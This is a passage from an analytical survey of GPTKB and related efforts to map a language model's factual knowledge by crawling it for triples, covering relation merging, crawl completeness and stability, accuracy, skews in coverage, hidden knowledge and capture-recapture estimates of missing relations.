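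The restriction keeps the crawl manageable, but it excludes many of the relations that researchers study by other methods. A crawl can record that Miles Davis played the trumpet, but it never queries the model about trumpets, so it does not record that they are made of brass or have valves. Relations between ordinary things, such as causes and effects or parts and wholes, can appear only by accident, as can opposites, plurals and arithmetic. The 14 linguistic and commonsense relations in Hernandez and colleagues' list start from words such as adjectives or the names of fruits, so a crawl would miss them even if the model could complete every one correctly.

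In the first version, more than 60% of triples ended in an object that the program did not treat as an entity, such as a date, a number or a phrase, so the crawl stopped there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their triples cover only encyclopedic knowledge and that models also have linguistic and procedural knowledge.

### Merging the names

GPT-4o-mini used 788,000 different names for relations in the first crawl. Many were obvious duplicates, such as *instanceOf*, *InstanceOf* and *isA*. To merge them, the program goes through the names in order of how many triples use them, starting with the most common. It converts each name into a vector with a smaller model and finds the most similar of the more common names. If the similarity is above a threshold, the name joins the more common name's group. Otherwise it starts its own group, which counts as a new relation.

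The threshold depends on how common the name is:

$$\text{threshold}(r) = \alpha \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}$$

Here $f(r)$ is the number of triples that use the name $r$, and $f_{\max}$ is the number for the most common name. The constant $\alpha$ was 1.2 in an early version of the paper. The most common name was *instanceOf*, with 3.1 million triples. The other triple counts and the similarities in this example are invented.

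| Name | Triples | Most similar commoner name | Similarity | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *instanceOf* | 3,100,000 | none | | | starts a group |
| *isA* | 5,000 | *instanceOf* | 0.70 | 0.68 | joins *instanceOf* |
| *InstanceOf* | 200 | *instanceOf* | 0.98 | 0.43 | joins *instanceOf* |
| *rivalBand* | 1 | *bandMember* | 0.45 | 0 | joins *bandMember* |

The first two merges are correct, but *isA* only just passes. If it had 50,000 triples instead of 5,000, its threshold would be 0.87 and it would stay separate, even though its meaning would be the same. The last merge is a mistake, which happens because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A name that occurs only once therefore has a threshold of 0 and joins its nearest neighbour, however weak the resemblance. Names with more than about 257,000 triples can never join another group, because their threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible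 similarity.

Groups can also contain dissimilar names. For example, *isAPartOf* might join *isA* and so end up in the same relation as *instanceOf*, even if it has little similarity to *instanceOf*.

This rule reduced the 788,000 names to 1,804 relations. The project adjusted the similarity threshold in January 2025, according to GPTKB's *Latest release* page. Giordano and Razniewski later reported 567,000 relations for the same crawl, 314 times as many. There were still 101 million triples, so the model had not supplied any new facts.

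A minimum threshold shows how such a jump can happen. If the threshold in the example could never fall below 0.75, *rivalBand* would correctly survive as a relation. So would every other rare name without a close match, and most names in a crawl are likely to be rare. But *isA* would separate from *instanceOf*, because their similarity is only 0.70. No single cutoff gets both cases right, since similar wording is an imperfect sign of similar meaning.

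The first total, 1,804, is close to the 1,661 Wikidata properties that link items to each other. The second total is about a third of the 1.7 million phrases that ReVerb collected from the web. The same answers can therefore look like a curated database or like raw text extraction, depending on one setting.

The next version, GPTKB v1.5, wrongly merged some relations and left duplicates of others. Ghosh and colleagues found that it had merged *founder* with *founder of*, which are nearly identical as text, although the first links a company to a person and the second links a person to a company. After merging, *locatedIn* and *location* were still separate and both among the ten most frequent relations, with 2.1 million and 1.1 million triples. We would expect a rule that is strictest for common names to leave such duplicates, and they affect far more triples than duplicates among rare names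 do.

### Merging during the crawl

Showing the model the existing relation names before it answered could have avoided some of this cleaning, but Hu and colleagues decided against it for the first version because such long prompts would have cost too much. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a cheaper method for GPTKB 2.0, which elicits facts from GPT-5.1 and uses a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to recognise named entities and decide which names to merge.

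When GPT-5.1 uses a new relation name, the program retrieves the most similar relations already in the knowledge base. It gives GPT-5-mini the new name, the triple it came from and a short description of each candidate. GPT-5-mini either picks a match or answers that there is none, in which case the name becomes a new relation and GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of it for later comparisons. The program stores the names it has handled, so it doesn't need to check a name such as *locatedIn* every time it appears.

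This should work better than comparing names alone, because the triple shows which way a relation runs and what kinds of things it links. Merging relations and describing new ones cost about $84, or 1.2% of the budget. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 89% of merges and 91% of decisions to keep relations separate were correct.

Entities were a harder problem. Earlier versions identified each entity only by its name, so a question about Munich could return facts about the city or about the 2005 film. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity its own description and includes it in the question. The program also has to delay some decisions, because two requests running at the same time could each add the same new entity without detecting the other. These delays are one reason the crawl took 70 days.

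Some of the remaining relations are distinct but still make the total hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5.1 produced the relation *distanceToDresden* between Chemnitz and 75 km. This fact links two cities and a distance, but one of the cities is part of the relation's name. The model could produce another such relation for every city it can name. Hu and colleagues point out that the merging step is right to keep these relations separate, since the distance to Dresden is not the distance to Leipzig. But if the map allowed a relation to include a second city, it would need only one entry for all of them.

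### Why the number of relations fell

The three main versions of GPTKB have progressively fewer relations, although they come from progressively newer models.

| | First version | Version 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
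| Relation names before merging | 788,000 | 936,000 | at most about 823,500 |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 207,633 |
| Cost of requests | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |

A newer model can appear to know fewer relations because of how its answers are merged. The clearest evidence comes from the first two crawls, which produced almost the same number of triples. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 used 936,000 relation names, 19% more than GPT-4o-mini, but its total after merging was 33% lower. The merging step kept 41 relations for every 100 names GPT-4.1 used, compared with 72 for GPT-4o-mini.

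For GPTKB 2.0, the number of names is an estimate based on the 823,500 times the program asked GPT-5-mini to compare a relation with existing ones. The program may have checked some names more than once. If it checked most only once, about 25 relations remained for every 100 names, which would make the merging the most thorough since the threshold changed.

The size of the crawl also matters. GPTKB 2.0 has fewer than 40% as many triples as the earlier versions, and the program had asked GPT-5.1 about only a million or so of the knowledge base's 1.6 million entities. A longer crawl would presumably have found more relations. But dividing relations by triples doesn't correct for size, because common relations such as *occupation* turn up early and new ones become rarer as a crawl continues. In version 1.5, ten relations accounted for about 20 million of the 100 million triples.

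Finally, models differ in how many facts they list. In a test for GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini gave 33, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, gave only 8. The prompt also changed, suggesting 25 to 50 or more facts for very popular subjects, half as many as before. A shorter list is less likely to include unusual relations, even if the model knows them. A fair comparison would require questioning the models about the same subjects with the same prompt, then merging the names by the same rule.

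The number of requests and the cost of a crawl are no better as measures of knowledge, because both depend on when the researchers stop and how carefully they process the answers. Version 1.5 took over 9 million requests, according to *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*. GPTKB 2.0 took 47.7 million requests and produced far fewer triples, but 33.7 million of those requests were only to check whether an object was a named entity. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that a crawl of GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, would cost about $825,000 if a model's knowledge grew in proportion to its size. The crawl of GPT-4.1 cost less than 2% of that, but it stopped at about the same number of triples as the first crawl.

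### Relations that Wikidata did not have

A crawl that escapes the limits of fixed tests should find relations that existing lists lack, and even the small crawls of GPT-3 did. For sports teams, the model repeatedly gave a relation for the largest win, and for the Boston Celtics it gave the number of championships as 17. Cohen and colleagues report that Wikidata had no equivalent for either relation.

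The first version of GPTKB supplied examples on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues identified several relations that Wikidata did not model at all:

| Relation | Triples |
|---|---|
| *historical significance* | 342,000 |
| *art style* | 84,000 |
| *hobbies* | 24,000 |

Together these make up less than half a percent of the triples, but they are more than isolated cases. *Hobbies* would fit easily on a map, but *historical significance* is more like a heading, because its objects can be any description of why something mattered, and two people could reasonably write different descriptions.

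Two other relations of this kind, *notableWork* and *notableFor*, were among the ten most frequent in version 1.5, with 1.5 million and nearly 1 million triples. Ghosh and colleagues call such relations soft or subjective, and note that GPTKB puts much more emphasis on them than Wikidata does. They resemble *known for*, one of the graded relations on which human annotators disagreed. Because a crawl records only the triples the model generated, it does not settle where such a relation stops being true.

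A new fact does not always involve a new relation, either. Of the 41 triples about Vannevar Bush in the first version, more than ten were missing from Wikidata. One gave the number of his children, which was off by one. Another was that he invented the concept of hypertext.

Nobody has counted how many of the 567,000 relations are absent from Wikidata. Wikidata had about 12,000 properties in 2024, so the great majority can't have a property of their own. But many must be duplicates, mistakes or cases like *distanceToDresden*, and others may be present in Wikidata under a different name or as a chain of two properties. Checking a random sample of a few hundred by hand would take little work and give a rough answer. The researchers did this for entities but have not reported it for relations.

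Every relation that a crawl finds also has a name, because the model has to write one in each triple. The name is usually one that a person would understand at once, such as *art style*. Asking a model for facts is unlikely to bring out a regularity that it has learned but that no text describes, or a relation that it can work out but has no reason to mention. GPT-5.1 can surely say whether Canada has a larger area and fewer people than Germany, but when someone asks for facts about Canada, it will probably give the capital and the population instead.

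## Whether a crawl is complete, stable and accurate

Hu and colleagues wrote that the first version of GPTKB gives "comprehensive insights into what LLMs know (or believe)". They were more cautious in their limitations section, where they wrote that the results depend on the prompt and set only a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. The large crawls can't show which description is more accurate, because the researchers ran each one only once and stopped it before it ran out of subjects. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller crawls that researchers could afford to finish and repeat.

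### When a crawl ends

A crawl ends when the model's answers contain no new names and the queue of subjects is empty. In mid-2025, Giordano and Razniewski tested whether this ever happens by crawling three narrow topics: the ancient city of Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They used GPTKB's prompts but told the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 runs ended, ten for each topic. The table gives averages per run, with relation names counted before any merging.

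| Topic | Named entities | Triples | Relation names | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 11,671 | 1,163 | 20 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 1,137 | 233 | 11 |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 1,656 | 241 | 8 |

Whether a crawl ends depends on how many new subjects each answer adds. If every subject leads on average to $m$ others that are not yet in the queue, the expected total from one starting point is

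$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

as long as $m$ is below 1. That gives 10 subjects for $m = 0.9$ and 100 for $m = 0.99$. If $m$ stays above 1, the total grows without limit. In a real crawl, $m$ starts high and falls as the answers increasingly repeat names that are already in the queue. But a model can also produce new names without knowing anything new, and then $m$ may never fall far enough.

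This happened when Giordano and Razniewski translated the Babylon prompt. The crawls in seven of ten languages ended, but those in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours, compared with about three hours for English. The Italian crawl kept producing longer versions of names it already had, such as "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam) and then "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (the government of Elam during the Babylonian period). The program compares names as text, so it treated each version as a new subject.

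The results also depended on the model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B both finished in about an hour, with 960 and 737 entities respectively. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the small European model Teuken did not finish in 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout's crawl, which was meant to cover one ancient city, had produced 440,000 entities, 264 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini's. Some were off topic, such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Others were codes in the style of Wikidata's identifiers, many of them invented. Teuken kept repeating a syllable in a king's name ("Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu"), and each repetition counted as another entity.

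The first GPTKB contains milder cases, such as fictional characters called Agent 71 and Agent 72. Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl after ten layers, so we don't know how long that series would have become.

A crawl that ends may still have missed most of what the model could have produced. The ten Babylon runs had about 11,700 triples each, but together they contained 53,320 different ones. Some of these are rewordings of the same fact, but each run still emptied its queue after collecting only a fraction of what the model produced across all ten. Two runs gave seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, and the other eight gave none. All ten runs started from King Hammurabi, yet the number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40.

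The result for narrow topics also does not carry over to a crawl of everything, because one topic that never finishes would keep the whole crawl running. Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule of thumb for crawls that have to be stopped early. Babylon took 20 layers to finish, so a crawl stopped at layer $n$ should have finished the topics it reached by layer $n - 20$. By this rule, the first GPTKB did not finish any topic as broad as Babylon. It could have finished a topic as narrow as the DAX 40, but only if it reached that topic within its first two layers.

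### Repeating the same crawl

To compare two runs, Giordano and Razniewski divide the number of names in both by the number of names in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In their example, one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one of four distinct names, so the score is 0.25, although both found the same temple.

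For Babylon, the average score was 0.33 for entities and 0.43 for relations. A score of 0.33 means that, of all the names that appear in either run, a third appear in both. For example, two runs that have 100 names each and share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. So about half of a run's entity names and about 60% of its relation names recur in the next run. The runs differed even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

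They also compared names by meaning, using vectors from a smaller model and a strict similarity threshold. By this measure, 58% of entities had a match in another run, compared with 61% and 69% for the other two topics. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but its wording varies. The results only partly support this. Exact matches also count as matches in meaning and already account for about half of the entities, so different wording explains little of the disagreement.

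In a sample of 20 entities that were in the first Babylon run but apparently not in the second, five were in the second run under a slightly different name, and two were there but not classified as named entities. Three were missing because the model did not state the relation that led to them. The other ten were missing because the second run never reached the entity that led to them, so one omission early in a crawl can remove a whole branch.

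Agreement was higher for well-known entities. For Babylon, the exact score rose from 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata to 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements. Crawling's main advantage over a fixed list is that it finds things the list lacks, but those findings are the least likely to recur.

The same question can get different answers. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The replies fell mainly into two groups, 52 with about 21 triples each and 32 with about 38. The 52 shorter replies contained 79 distinct triples in total, so a typical one included about a quarter of them.

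Giordano and Razniewski then changed one setting at a time. The table shows how similar the Babylon entities were between runs.

| What varied between runs | Exact score | Matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting entity | 0.33 | 58% |
| Randomness (temperature 1 instead of 0) | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language of the prompt, with answers translated into English | 0.06 | 28% |

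The starting entity made no measurable difference, even when it was an obscure goddess instead of a famous king. This is good evidence that starting from Vannevar Bush did not shape GPTKB. The figure for different models looks better than it should because it covers only the three models that finished.

The language of the prompt had by far the largest effect. GPT-4.1-mini named 412 entities in Turkish, 1,093 in Polish and 6,016 in Russian. Machine translation makes the overlap between these crawls look smaller than it is, but it can't explain the differences in entity counts. The parameters were the same each time, so at most one of the crawls could be a full record of what the model knows about Babylon.

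Combining runs makes the results more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski compared three groups of three runs, keeping only the entities that appeared in every run of a group, matches by meaning rose from 58% to 75%. For the final version of each topic, they kept the triples found in at least three of ten runs.

| Triples found in | Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 run | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
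| at least 3 runs | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| all 10 runs | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

This is a sensible way to get a reliable core, but it discards about three quarters of the Babylon triples. Some of those are inventions or rewordings, and others are facts that the model outputs only occasionally. Someone who wants as many relations as possible would do better to pool all the runs and check the rare relations separately.

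### How many of the triples are true

Reported accuracy rose from 31% in the first version of GPTKB to 75% in version 1.5 and 94.5% in GPTKB 2.0. The models improved, but the researchers also changed how they judged the triples.

| Version | Judge | Evidence | True | Plausible | Implausible or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama 3.1 70B | five search results | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| 1.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | five search results | 75% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
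| 2.0 | one of the researchers | web sources and a description of the subject | 94.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 2.0 | language model | its own web searches and the description | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.0 | language model | its own web searches only | 80.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% |

"Plausible" means that the evidence fits the triple without stating it, so the 31% for the first version is the share that a few lines of search results could confirm. The true accuracy could be much higher. Version 1.5 had the same judge and the same kind of search, but far fewer plausible triples and more than twice as many false ones. GPT-4.1, which produced version 1.5, is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so we would expect more true triples from it, not more false ones. The judge chose between three labels for version 1.5 instead of four, which may have moved many doubtful cases from "plausible" to "false".

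A test of different judges on GPTKB 2.0 suggests that the 19.5% false rate for version 1.5 may partly reflect a judge that treated missing evidence as a contradiction. Hu and colleagues compared Llama 4 Scout, which had to use fixed search queries, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write their own. All three labeled between 76% and 84% of triples true, but Llama labeled 20% false and none plausible, while the other two labeled less than 2% false. The judge for version 1.5 also relied on fixed queries.

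The last two rows of the table, from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), show how much the description matters. Giving the judge a description is reasonable, because a triple about John Martin is hard to check without knowing which John Martin it concerns. However, GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, and the researchers acknowledge that its text could bias the judge. Without descriptions, the figure for version 2.0 is 80%, not far above the 75% for version 1.5.

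The human check covered only 200 triples, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points in either direction. A second researcher labelled 100 of the same triples, agreed with the first on 90 of them, and judged 90% of the 100 to be true.

The first GPTKB paper gives better evidence that stronger models produce more true facts, as it compared three models using one method. Web searches confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o, in crawls of about 20,000 entities each.

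A false triple does less harm to a map of relations than to an encyclopedia. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not verify. In 32 of them the object was wrong, and nine more had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. One of the 32 listed William McKinley, who became US president in 1897, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. The triple is false, but *current representative* is still a real relation that GPT-4.1 can use.

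Only the remaining nine had a dubious relation, probably because the merging step had put it in the wrong group. One of them listed a television series' Internet Movie Database code as its "method". If a quarter of all triples fail and 18% of the failures are of this kind, about 4 or 5% of triples have the wrong relation. This estimate is rough because the sample is tiny. The share could be much higher among rare relations, where one bad merge can affect every triple with that relation.

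### Marriages recorded in one direction

If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 *spouse* triples in the first GPTKB (2.5%) had a matching triple in the other direction. Only 6,000 of the 61,000 triples that named a parent company had a counterpart that listed the subsidiary. In version 1.5, the share with a match was 16% for spouses and 23% for siblings, the highest among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations.

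Some of these gaps may come from how the crawl works rather than from missing knowledge in the model. A crawl may stop before it reaches the second spouse, or list that person under another name. One crawl of *The Big Bang Theory* had separate entries for Bernadette Rostenkowski, Bernadette Rostenkowski-Wolowitz and Bernadette Wolowitz. The model may also encode the marriage but omit it from a short list of facts.

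Ghosh and colleagues tested the last possibility by taking 100 marriages recorded for only one spouse and asking GPT-4.1 who the other spouse was married to. It gave the expected name in 9 cases, no answer in 13 and a made-up answer in the other 78. Incomplete lists therefore explain few of the gaps. The test doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry". Some of the original triples were presumably false, so they had no correct reverse for the model to give. The prompts also often asked about the less famous spouse, about whom the model had learned less.

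Calderon and colleagues offer a better explanation for at least some of the failures. Models often seem to hold the link in both directions but fail to produce the name in one of them. When GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had encoded. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

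A mapmaker therefore cannot infer a relation's properties from how often it appears in each direction. In version 1.5, 4,841 relations have at least one mirrored pair, including *founder* and *author*, which look symmetric only because of wrong merges. A strict rule, such as requiring half of the pairs to be mirrored, would exclude even *spouse*, while a lenient one would include *author*.

Some relations also mix different kinds of information. In version 1.5, the objects of *children* are sometimes people and sometimes the number of children. Confusing one entity with another causes further errors. Hu and colleagues compared GPTKB 2.0 with a version that identified entities by name alone. That version listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21.

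### Skew from the model and skew from the prompt

Ghosh and colleagues also examined which topics and people version 1.5 covers, in an audit they revised in 2026. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities and 24% to the arts. Technology accounted for 4% and science for 0.2%, and almost none belonged to mathematics or health. GPT-4.1 had generated these categories and given mathematics and science the same rank as the humanities.

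The design of the crawl is a more likely cause of this contrast than the audit's explanation, a gap in the model's knowledge. Only named entities become subjects, so the program never queries GPT-4.1 about prime numbers or blood pressure, however much the model knows about them.

The imbalance in nationality is harder to explain. Of the nationalities recorded in version 1.5, 31.5% were American and 12.4% British, although these countries have about 4% and 1% of the world's population. About 1% were Chinese, while China has nearly 18% of the population. GPTKB 2.0 has a similar imbalance, with 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China. The prompts were all in English and the training text was probably mostly English, and either could produce this result. Crawling the same model with Chinese prompts would be a good way to separate the two causes, since the language of the prompt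 had such a large effect on the Babylon crawls.

Automatic language detection classified 91.5% of the triples in version 1.5 as English. When a chain of triples led from an English entity to one in another language, it returned to English only 22.6% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model organises much of its non-English knowledge in separate clusters. The pattern might instead arise because the model tends to reply in the language of the name in the question, so that one Japanese name leads to several more. GPTKB 2.0 can't help settle this, because its prompt accepts only English names in Latin script.

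The gender results are the most surprising. GPTKB 1.5 labels 196,000 subjects female and 168,000 male, whereas Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. The first GPTKB also had more female labels than male (15,000 to 8,000), but GPTKB 2.0 has about twice as many male labels as female.

The audit attributes the surplus of women in version 1.5 to deliberate efforts to remove gender bias from the model. That may be part of the reason, but only 22% of the people in version 1.5 have a gender label, and the model may mention gender more often when the person is a woman. In the first GPTKB, 47% of first names were male and 37% female, the reverse of what the gender labels suggest. Among politicians in version 1.5, the labels give about three women for every man, which is very unlikely to be true of all the politicians it lists.

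None of the prompts includes a request for gender, so this pattern comes from the model. But it reflects what the model outputs, which can differ a lot from the knowledge it contains. A model that could give the gender of nearly all these people gives it for about a fifth of them, so judging the relation by its frequency would badly underestimate how widely the model can apply it. The same caution applies to every relation in a crawl.

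### Knowledge that does not appear in the answers

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use the term "stated knowledge" for what a model says in reply to an open request. To measure it, they built a benchmark of 10,000 entities and asked models for everything they know about a subject. A crawl collects the same kind of knowledge. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes crawls that collected encyclopedia articles instead of triples, about a million from GPT-5-mini and 120,000 each from a Llama and a DeepSeek model. A later paper on the project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), checked a sample of the articles claim by claim and concluded that the models' main failure is "silence, not error".

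Silence could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it fails to state it. The study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that a classifier could often pick out right answers that a model rarely or never gave, shows that the second happens. They measure knowledge of a question by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

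The score for each answer can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden representations. One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so $K = 3/8 = 0.375$. The classifier, which used the hidden representations, ranked the right answer higher in all eight. A crawl of Gemma would probably have recorded BMW as the maker of the bus.

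Part of this hidden knowledge comes out if someone suggests the answer. When the researchers asked the models whether a given answer was true, the responses ranked answers better than the models' probability of producing them did, for every model and relation tested. In the bus example, this method got five of the eight pairs right. A crawl can't easily use this method, because it would already need the right answer to suggest it.

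A model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it, and this happens more often with rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the rare facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular facts it had encoded. Most entities in a crawl are obscure, so this weakness affects most of the crawl's questions.

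The number of facts a model states can also change while its stored knowledge stays nearly the same. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that letting a model reason first brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise practically unreachable. However, if the model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

Further training has a similar effect. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They rewarded correct answers given without reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers there. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. On one set of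 questions that people typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%.

The original models could usually produce the newly recalled answers too when given 256 attempts. Training had mostly turned these answers from rare outputs into first choices. The trained models got 6–13% right even on questions where the right answer had not appeared in 128 attempts. They did not really improve on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions that the models almost never answered correctly before training. Crawls before and after such training would presumably give noticeably different maps of almost the same knowledge.

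All this is strong evidence that a crawl misses facts, but weaker evidence that it misses relations. The recall studies tested whether models could produce particular facts, not whether their answers left out a whole relation. A crawl needs only one triple that uses *manufacturer* to put that relation on the map, and even a false triple, like the one about BMW, is enough. It misses a relation only if the model never states a triple that uses it, and nobody has measured how often that happens. This is most likely with relations that hold mainly between obscure things, where recall is weakest and repeated crawls agree least.

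## What a fuller map would have to specify

Christ and colleagues contrast their work with "a comprehensive map", which they consider infeasible for now. *Epistemic Twins*, a proposal from April 2026, argues that researchers should build a comprehensive record of what a language model knows. "Comprehensive" means something different in each paper, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

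The proposal attributes availability bias to studies of a model's internals as well as to benchmarks. It suggests instead building an "epistemic twin", a large symbolic approximation of the model that people can read and search. Its software link leads to GPTKB, so the existing crawls are presumably early twins. "Comprehensive" here means that researchers collect the knowledge without choosing topics or hypotheses in advance. The first GPTKB paper by Hu and colleagues uses the word similarly but limits it to knowledge about named entities. Christ and colleagues use it to describe the finished result, which would have to include relations that a model contains only implicitly.

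A twin can be comprehensive in the first sense and still omit most of what the second requires. Even so, it can be useful, because the crawls have already revealed patterns that few people would have thought to test, such as the surplus of women in version 1.5. But a relation's absence from a twin is not evidence that the model lacks it. To support claims about absence or coverage, a map would need a defined population, a rule for when two relations are the same, and an estimate of what is missing. It would also need to extend beyond named entities and English, record the exact model and prompt, and show which relations the model uses internally. Existing methods partly meet each of these requirements.

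### What to count

In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) measure a knowledge base against an ideal version that contains every true statement about a chosen topic. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. They warn that the ideal exists only for topics with clear limits, such as the members of the United Nations. Albert Einstein's hobbies have no such limits, because he played the violin but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should also count.

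The ideal map of a model would contain what the model knows or believes, including its mistakes, so a test of the model has to determine what belongs on the map. For example, the population to be mapped could be every relation name the model uses when given one fixed prompt about each subject on a fixed list. Researchers could then draw subjects at random and generalise from the sample.

A crawl does not give a random sample, because the model supplies the next subjects and tends to supply familiar ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at several levels of difficulty. About 82% fell into the two easiest of seven tiers regardless of the difficulty requested, so Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata and databases of researchers. WD-KNOWN is a random sample of Wikidata facts, so its population is well defined but limited to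 Wikidata's relations. Drawing only the subjects from Wikidata and letting the model name the relations would avoid that limit.

The rule for merging relations matters just as much, since the same GPTKB answers gave totals of 1,804 and 567,000 under different rules. For the larger total, Hu and colleagues kept the similarity threshold between 0.75 and 0.95, choosing the upper limit by inspecting small samples. GPTKB 2.0 has a better rule, which compares names in context, and cross-evaluation provides a rule based on the model's representations. These two rules can disagree. For example, the decoders for a city's country and a food's country are nearly interchangeable, but anyone comparing the names would keep the relations separate. A map should therefore state which rule it uses, and preferably give the total under both.

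### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, known as mark and recapture or capture-recapture. In the example that Razniewski and colleagues give, a biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish in a new catch have marks. If the marked fish also make up 40% of the whole pond, it contains 7/0.4, or about 17 fish. (The true number in the example is 18.) In general, if the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish and $m$ fish are in both, the estimated total is

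$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two crawls of the same model can serve as the two catches, with relation names in place of fish. In the repeated Babylon crawls by Giordano and Razniewski, the overlap score $J$ for relation names averaged 0.43. If both runs contain $n$ names, then

$$J = \frac{m}{2n - m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{2J}{1+J}\,n = \frac{0.86}{1.43}\,n \approx 0.60n$$

and the estimated total is

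$$\hat{N} = \frac{n^2}{0.60n} \approx 1.66n$$

An average run had 1,163 relation names, which gives a total of about 1,930. Two runs together would contain about 1,630 of them, leaving about 300 in neither.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that every name is equally likely to appear. But a name that appears in one run is more likely than average to appear in the other, because both runs use the same model and prompt, which make some names more likely than others. This raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model could use 4,200 relation names for Babylon, of which 1,000 have an 80% chance of appearing in any run and 3,200 have a 10% chance. An average run contains 800 + 320 = 1,120 names, and two runs share 640 + 32 = 672. The overlap score is again 0.43, but the formula gives a total of 1,867, less than half the true number.

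Spelling variants have the opposite effect, raising the estimate. If a model had only 1,000 relations and stated them all in every run, but chose randomly between two spellings of each, two runs would share about 500 names, and the formula would give 2,000. Giordano and Razniewski also compared items by meaning and matched 53% to 67% of them, depending on the kind of item. Even if the figure for relations was as high as 67%, the estimate would fall only to about 1.5$n$. But their threshold was strict, so it probably missed many synonyms. The two errors might cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

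The choice of runs to compare makes an even bigger difference. For Babylon's entities, the formula gives about 2$n$ when the two prompts are identical and almost 9$n$ when they are in different languages. The second figure is unreliable because those runs varied greatly in size and machine translation created many false mismatches. Still, the difference shows that the formula estimates what a certain set of prompts would produce, not everything the model knows.

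More runs help, because names that appear only once indicate how many have not appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimator uses this idea:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/T}$$

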